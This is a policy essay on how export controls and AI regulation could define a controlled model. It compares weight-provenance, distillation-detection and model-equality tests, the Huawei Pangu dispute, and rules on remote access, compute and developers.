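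Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, look instead for traces of something that was random in one training run: the order of the data. Developers usually shuffle their training text, and models remember what they read late in training slightly better than what they read early. A fine-tune of Model A should therefore find A's late passages a little more predictable than its early ones. An independent model has no reason to. The test statistic is the rank correlation between

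log(p(i) / q(i)) and t(i)

where p(i) is the suspect model's probability for passage i, q(i) is that of an unrelated reference model, and t(i) is the passage's position in A's training. Dividing by q(i) allows for the fact that some passages are easier to predict than others. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tunes of open models with between 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. All but six gave p-values of about 10^-8 or less.

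The developer must have kept a record of the order of its training data, though it can run the test on a random sample of passages. It also needs the suspect model's probabilities, or enough of that model's answers to estimate them.

A second version of the test needs only text that the suspect model wrote. The developer repeats the last part of its training several times on reshuffled data, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained copies. This worked with as little as a few hundred tokens, but for Model A, repeating the last 1% of training once would take 1.5 × 10^24 operations. Making ten copies would exceed the EU's compute threshold for a model with systemic risk. Another method uses less compute because it requires no retraining, but it needs several hundred thousand tokens.

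*Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, tests whether an online service is running exactly the model it advertises. The null hypothesis is that the served and advertised models are the same, so a low p-value is evidence that they differ. The researchers checked 31 services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 gave answers with a different distribution from that of Meta's published weights. An official could use such a test to help check that a company was running the version it was licensed to run. The test can't show whether a model was derived from model A, because a fine-tune of A would fail it just as an unrelated model would.

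*One Token Is Enough* (2026) tries to identify a model by repeatedly asking it, in several languages, for one-word answers, such as a random number from 1 to 100. A model gives some answers more often than others, so the frequencies form a fingerprint. The paper distinguishes between a checkpoint, a service that runs it, and a family of related checkpoints, because companies routinely sell one set of weights under several labels. A rule that controls models by name would be better if it made the same distinction.

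### Detecting a student

The weight tests would not link the student (e) to its teacher. Zhu and colleagues count a student as independent of its teacher, and *Training Leaves Traces* labels its distilled students as unrelated, because both classify models by whether they inherited weights.

Kuditipudi and colleagues instead test the null hypothesis that the suspect model is statistically independent of A's training run. A student trained on A's answers is not independent of that run, so their method could in principle detect the connection. But their large experiment was on fine-tunes, and a student may retain too little trace of the order of A's training data for the method to work.

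A developer can make distillation easier to detect by watermarking its model's answers, using a secret rule that makes the model slightly favour some words over others. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that student models trained on watermarked text pick up this preference. With access to a student's weights, they could detect it at a p-value below 10^-5 even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. However, the developer must start watermarking before anyone collects the answers. Watermarked text also spreads across the web, so a positive result would not show whether the student's developer had taken the answers deliberately. The original developer's records of who requested millions of answers may be better evidence of that.

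The table shows what three of these methods would probably find when comparing Model A's relatives with A.

| Relative | File hash | Independence test on weights | Equality test on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Checkpoint | Different | Related | Different |
| (b) Fine-tune | Different | Related | Different |
| (c) 4-bit copy | Different | Related | The same or slightly different |
| (d) Copy with adapter | A's part matches if it is a separate file | Related | Different |
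| (e) Student | Different | Independent | Different |
| (f) Two products | The same | Related | Depends on the safeguards |

Traces in the weights survive ordinary fine-tuning, compression and merging fairly well. It is less clear whether they would survive someone trying to hide a model's origin, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't list every change that would preserve a model's behaviour. Deliberate marks can be more fragile. Kuditipudi and colleagues say that fine-tuning often destroys a watermark that a developer has trained into the weights. A clear positive from a test with a known error rate is therefore strong evidence that two models are related, but a negative may mean only that the traces have faded.

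### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On 30 June 2025, Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters. Within days, an entity called HonestAGI posted a report on GitHub alleging that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. The report's unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, according to Zhang (2025).

HonestAGI looked at the attention weights, which help determine which earlier tokens a model uses. It measured how widely these weights were spread in each layer, then compared the pattern across layers in the two models and found a correlation of 0.927. HonestAGI also pointed to a line in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

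Huawei's research laboratory denied the next day that it had trained Pangu from another company's model and said it had made key innovations of its own, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). It acknowledged using other open-source code but said it had followed the relevant standards (Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). The report later disappeared from GitHub, but an archived copy survived (The Decoder).

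A correlation of 0.927 isn't conclusive, because the measure reduces billions of weights to one figure for each of a few dozen layers, and models with similar designs may show similar patterns. Critics on GitHub replied that the measure also gave scores above 0.8 for other pairs of models, including one from Alibaba and one from another Chinese company, Baichuan. The correlation also isn't a p-value, and there were no results for many pairs known to be unrelated that would show how unusual 0.927 was. The copyright line is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but a company can run its own weights with someone else's code.

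Both companies had published their weights, so outsiders could have run a test with a better-known error rate. They would still have had to choose how to compare the models, since Pangu divides its weights among many expert blocks and Qwen 2.5 14B does not. If an export licence had depended on the answer, both sides would have needed to know in advance which test would be used and what result would decide the question.

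### Clauses against avoidance

American export rules already prohibit actions intended to evade them. But designing a product to stay below a published limit is normally lawful, and CSET describes Nvidia's chips for China as legal. An anti-avoidance clause would also cover some arrangements that follow the wording of a rule but defeat its purpose.

American banking law has a narrow clause of this kind. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and anyone who splits a deposit into smaller ones to avoid the report commits a crime. A similar clause could apply when two companies each do part of a model's training so that neither reaches the compute threshold. Prosecutors would have to prove why the companies divided the work, which would be hard without incriminating emails. Intent would be even harder to prove against a company that trained a smaller model, since it could cite ordinary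 commercial reasons.

Rules that add parts together avoid the question of intent. BIS measures a chip's performance at the highest level of assembly, up to a whole circuit board, according to CSET, so a manufacturer gains nothing by mounting several weaker chips on one board. An export rule for models could likewise treat an adapter and its base model as one item, even if the exporter sends them separately, or two fine-tunes that the recipient will merge. This approach would not cover a distilled student model, because it contains no part of its teacher.

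### Lineage records and a presumption of descent

A law could require developers to record the origins of each model above a certain size. The record might list the parent models, the training compute, the order of the training data, and any teacher model that supplied a substantial share of the training text. It could also include a hash of the weights at each main stage of training. Developers can give officials these hashes without revealing the weights, and later use them to prove they had a particular file on a particular date, but a hash can't identify an altered copy.

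Large developers probably keep much of this information already, but someone who merges several models from Hugging Face may not know what went into them. A dishonest developer could also leave out a parent model. Officials could check a sample of records with the weight tests, and punishing a false statement would be easier than proving descent without records.

A presumption of descent would put the burden of proof on the exporter. A 2021 US law does this for imports. Customs officers presume that goods from Xinjiang, China, involve forced labour unless the importer gives clear and convincing evidence that they don't. For AI models, a very low p-value on a specified test could trigger the presumption. The exporter could rebut it with early checkpoints and training logs, which an honest independent developer of a large model is likely to have.

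This presumption seems fair for inherited weights, because the tests rarely mistake independent models for related ones when examiners use a strict threshold. It would be much less fair for distillation if similar answers were enough to trigger it, because the web contains so much chatbot text that a model could pick up similar answers there. It would also have little effect on a foreign developer that never applies for an American licence and has no business that American officials can reach.

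### "Substantially similar" models

American drug law takes a broader approach. Chemists used to get around the list of banned drugs by slightly changing a molecule. The Federal Analogue Act of 1986 therefore treats an unlisted substance intended for human consumption as a banned drug if it is close enough to a listed one. Most courts require a "substantially similar" chemical structure and either a substantially similar effect or evidence that the seller claimed or intended such an effect.

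In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado dismissed charges over one substance because the law was too vague as applied to it. Chemists could not agree on whether its structure was "substantially similar" to those of the listed drugs. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the substance was controlled, or knew the features that made it an analogue. The Court thought this requirement reduced any problem of vagueness.

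An equivalent rule for models could use inherited weights in place of chemical structure and capabilities in place of the drug's effect. The 4-bit copy (c) would be similar to A in both respects. The student (e) might have similar capabilities but none of A's weights, so a rule that required both similarities would not cover it. If similar capabilities were enough, the rule would also cover a rival's independently developed model, and it would become a capability test with no stated threshold score.

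Inherited weights are easier to prove than similar chemical structure, because the tests for inherited weights have measured error rates. Similar capabilities are harder to define. If model A solves 70 of BIS's 100 intrusion tasks and another model solves 61, lawyers could argue either way about whether the two are substantially similar, and the answer might differ for biology.

The government's letter on the H20 chip used more exact wording. Nvidia (2025) disclosed that the licence requirement covered the H20 "and any other circuits achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Nvidia could compare a new design with the H20's known figures, though "combination thereof" left it unclear how much more of one type of bandwidth would make up for less of the other. Commerce could have worded its June 2026 letter to Anthropic similarly, to cover Fable 5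 and any other model that matched Fable 5's score on a stated test.

Vagueness would also do less harm in export licensing than in a criminal trial, because an exporter can ask BIS about a model before sending it. To answer consistently, officials would need a margin, such as ten tasks above or below A's score. If they published the margin, a company could aim for a score just outside it, as Nvidia did with link speed.

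## Controlling access or the company instead of the model

Anyone applying a test for "substantially similar" models still has to start from one model and work out how far the control extends beyond it. Some proposals are meant to avoid that question by regulating who may use a model, who may rent the computers needed to train and run one, or how its developer behaves. These proposals mostly depend on a known company keeping the weights on its own servers.

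### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Commerce's June 2026 order required a licence for foreigners merely to use the two Claude models. *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) calls this an unprecedented use of technology-transfer laws. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that such use could count as a deemed export even when the model and the user are both in the United States.

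The government's best argument is probably that access slowly transfers the model through distillation. But a deemed export requires a "release", which BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* defines as an inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreigner, or an oral or written exchange of either. Model A's customers see its answers but none of its 2.5 trillion weights. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS said in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release.

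Harvard Law Review also compares distillation with reverse engineering. Giving a foreigner object code inside the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison is imperfect, because BIS expressly excluded object code and American agencies allege that distillation is already happening on an industrial scale. However, a successful distiller ends up with a student like (e), so on this theory A's developer would be exporting a model that someone else has yet to train.

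A government lawyer might also compare a customer's login to a software key. Since December 2024, BIS has expressly classified a key that lets someone use a program under the same entry as the program. But if a login counted as a key, a password for any controlled program on an American server could need an export licence, which is hard to reconcile with Commerce's statements on cloud computing.

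DeButts (2014) lists three Commerce opinions on that subject, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In the earliest, BIS (2009) told a company that renting out computing capacity is a service outside the export rules, because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. The provider therefore doesn't have to ask customers their nationality. Under the 2011 opinion, discussed in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013), a provider doesn't need deemed-export licences for its own foreign administrators to maintain systems holding customers' controlled data.

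BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) covers the case closest to an AI service, in which customers use programs on the seller's server without downloading them. BIS found no export of software, even when foreign government agencies used encryption programs that would have required a licence if sent to them as copies.

Each opinion answers one company's question based on the facts that company supplied, so Commerce could say that AI is different. In 2014 BIS also noted that "there may be export of technology" in such a service. This leaves room for the narrower theory Rozenshtein describes. Under that theory, a model's answer explaining how to build a controlled hacking tool might count as technology, so sending it to a foreigner might itself be an export.

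Under that theory, the model's identity wouldn't matter, because the same answer would need a licence whether A, the fine-tune (b) or the student (e) produced it. But somebody would have to classify the answers. Rozenshtein thinks a ban on all foreign access would then depend on whether the company's filters work. Lutnick's letter also named models, not kinds of answer.

Commerce can also restrict some services even when nothing is exported. According to the 2009 opinion, an American provider needs a licence if it knows that its service will directly help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or help make missiles in certain countries. The current rules also cover some military-intelligence uses. These restrictions apply to any model, but only if the provider knows about the use, and online providers know little about most of their customers. The R Street Institute, a think tank that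 opposed the June order, notes that people sign up without stating their nationality, can disguise their location, and can get an American to forward the answers.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving Commerce explicit authority over remote use. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Rozenshtein sees the bill as a response to a limit of export controls, which have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of online software.

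The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) defines remote access as a foreign person's access, through a network, to an item under American jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's location. The definition applies only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that using the item could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The Act would also add remote access to the provision on individual notices, which would give a future letter like Lutnick's a much firmer legal basis.

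Most speakers in the House debate had chips in mind. Representative Bill Huizenga said of Chinese customers, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". But the word "item" is broad enough to include model weights, and Commerce would still have to say which weights it meant. If it restricted access to Model A, the developer might ask whether the order covered the 4-bit copy it uses at busy times. Customers couldn't tell the two copies apart, because both would have the same product name.

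The Senate bill seems narrower. PRIA's *Remote Access Security Act* summarizes it as covering foreigners who use rented cloud infrastructure to reach items on the Commerce Control List. Someone using a finished chatbot may not be renting infrastructure in that sense, and the list has had no entry for model weights since November. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief, recommends a broader definition of cloud infrastructure, mainly to ensure the law covers rented chips. The legislation was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

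### China's line between service and deployment

China's draft export catalogue doesn't restrict this kind of access. The commerce ministry told journalists that the test is whether restricted technology leaves China. Suppose a Chinese company had made Model A and kept the weights unpublished. It could serve a customer in Brazil from computers in Shanghai without a licence. If it copied the weights to its own cloud servers in São Paulo, it would need a licence but could get one automatically. It would also need a licence to install them on the customer's servers, but the ministry doesn't promise to approve that automatically.

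The customer might get identical answers in all three cases. The distinction makes sense if the aim is to keep technology under Chinese control, but it would not stop foreigners from using a model to attack networks.

The ministry also excludes "lightweight" deployment on users' own devices, even though this can send weights abroad. Officials would have to decide which copies are lightweight. At 4 bits per weight, the student (e) takes up 35 gigabytes and could run on a powerful desktop computer. If it ranked in the world's top ten, its developer and officials could disagree about whether installing it on a customer's desktop was lightweight deployment or local deployment of a restricted model.

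### Limiting computing power

The American rule of 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres when the supplier knows they will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. It doesn't define a controlled model. BIS (2026) describes the rule's aim as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on shipping chips.

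Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a total processing score of 12 million, at one data centre or across several that operate as a unit. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates a score of 790 million with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, so 12 million is about 760 chips. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after it receives the chips. Data centres already serving these customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

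The table shows how long it would take to make Model A and some of its relatives on 760 chips, if each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| Task | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Train Model A from the beginning | 1.5 × 10^26 | 15.6 years |
| Finish A from checkpoint (a) | 6 × 10^25 | 6.3 years |
| Make the fine-tune (b) from A's weights | 5 × 10^24 | 190 days |
| Train the student (e) on text already collected | 4.2 × 10^24 | 160 days |
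| Train an adapter on 100 million tokens | 2 × 10^20 | 11 minutes |

A customer just under the threshold therefore couldn't train a model like A in any useful time, but could easily adapt one and could also run one. At 80 gigabytes each, 760 chips have enough memory for about ten copies of A, or forty of the 4-bit copy. The rule hinders building new frontier models much more than using or modifying existing ones. It also seems not to cover Chinese companies that rent computers inside the United States, because it applies to shipments to foreign countries. The House bill would let Commerce control those rentals.

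Data centres have to identify companies instead of models, which isn't always simple. Manus, the agent company, had moved from China to Singapore, so a data centre would have had to investigate who controlled it. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres and chip exporters to check for direct and indirect ownership. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products. If a Chinese retailer fine-tuned a general-purpose model to suggest products, the same weights could also write malicious code, and the data centre would have to decide whether the exemption applied.

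### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose applying safety rules to large developers rather than to particular models. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier and expect those firms and their budgets to change more slowly than the models do.

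Much of Ball and Ramakrishnan's case concerns model identity. If a developer must make disclosures for each new model, the law has to say when a fine-tune or a combination of old models counts as new. They would instead have the developer report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it is training, storing or running. The developer might also have to report major decisions likely to increase capability or risk substantially, whatever it called the resulting product. A's developer would have to consider the checkpoint (a) and both products in (f), but would not have to decide whether they were the same model.

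Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks. Regulators supervise a bank as a whole because something else it does can make its products risky overnight, whereas they can approve each drug separately because a drug normally doesn't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Some of an AI developer's risks, such as careless protection of a secret training method or an employee who sabotages safety systems, likewise have little to do with any one model's properties. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if dangerous capabilities triggered regulation, developers would have a reason not to look for them, an incentive that a spending test doesn't create.

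California's Senate Bill 53 combines a test for models with one for companies. The law applies to developers based on their training compute, but a developer is a "large frontier developer" only if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights, among other things. Revenue is easy to check, but a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could spend billions and still not count as large, though the $1 billion spending test would cover it.

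Even this law depends on telling models apart. Any frontier developer, large or not, must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, but the law sets no numerical test for "substantially".

An export rule based on the developer would have a similar problem. It could bar large developers from sending any unpublished weights abroad without permission, so nobody would need to decide whether (b) was still Model A. But it would also cover those developers' harmless models, which officials could exempt only by setting a size or capability threshold.

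Small firms are the more serious gap. At the rental price used earlier, training the student (e) costs about $5.8 million, less than 1% of the spending threshold, and the *s1* fine-tune would cost under $15. A developer could also split itself into smaller companies, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts and regulators could handle that with existing tests for common control, especially because there are so few firms to watch. They have no comparable answer for dangerous models made well behind the frontier. They suggest making critical infrastructure more resilient, and warn that strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty.

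The table compares a rule on foreign access to "Model A" with a rule on A's developer.

| Relative | Rule on access to "Model A" | Rule on A's developer |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Checkpoint | Unclear, and customers rarely use one | Covered |
| (b) Fine-tune | Unclear unless the rule mentions modified versions | Covered if the developer made or holds it |
| (c) 4-bit copy | Probably covered | Covered if the developer made or holds it |
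| (d) Copy with adapter | Unclear unless the rule mentions modified versions | Covered if the developer made or holds it |
| (e) Student | Not covered, though fewer foreigners could collect A's answers | Covered if the developer made or holds it |
| (f) Two products | Both, if the name means the weights | Both covered |

### Stolen, sold and published weights

If a thief copies Model A, the rule on access no longer helps, because the thief doesn't need an account. The developer may have broken a duty to protect the weights, but penalising the developer won't recover them. Senate Bill 53 treats the theft of a frontier model's weights as a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. An investigator who later finds a 1.25-terabyte file on a foreign server has to show that it is a compressed copy of A, which requires the weight comparisons used to prove descent.

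The question comes up earlier if A's developer lawfully sells the weights to a smaller American company, which may be below any spending or revenue threshold. A rule that covered only large developers would then let the buyer send the weights abroad. The developer could forbid this in the contract, but would have to specify whether the ban covered fine-tunes, merges and student models.

Selling the whole company is easier to cover. China's interim rules require registration when a foreign party becomes the owner or controller of a listed technology. If a foreign buyer took over A's developer, it would acquire every checkpoint and fine-tune along with A. Officials would learn of the deal beforehand because A was listed, even if no other version was.

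Once a developer publishes the weights, any company with enough chips can host the model. A government that wanted to control access would have to deal with each host, and many would be abroad. It would also have to tell them which of the fine-tunes and compressed copies on their servers the rule covered.
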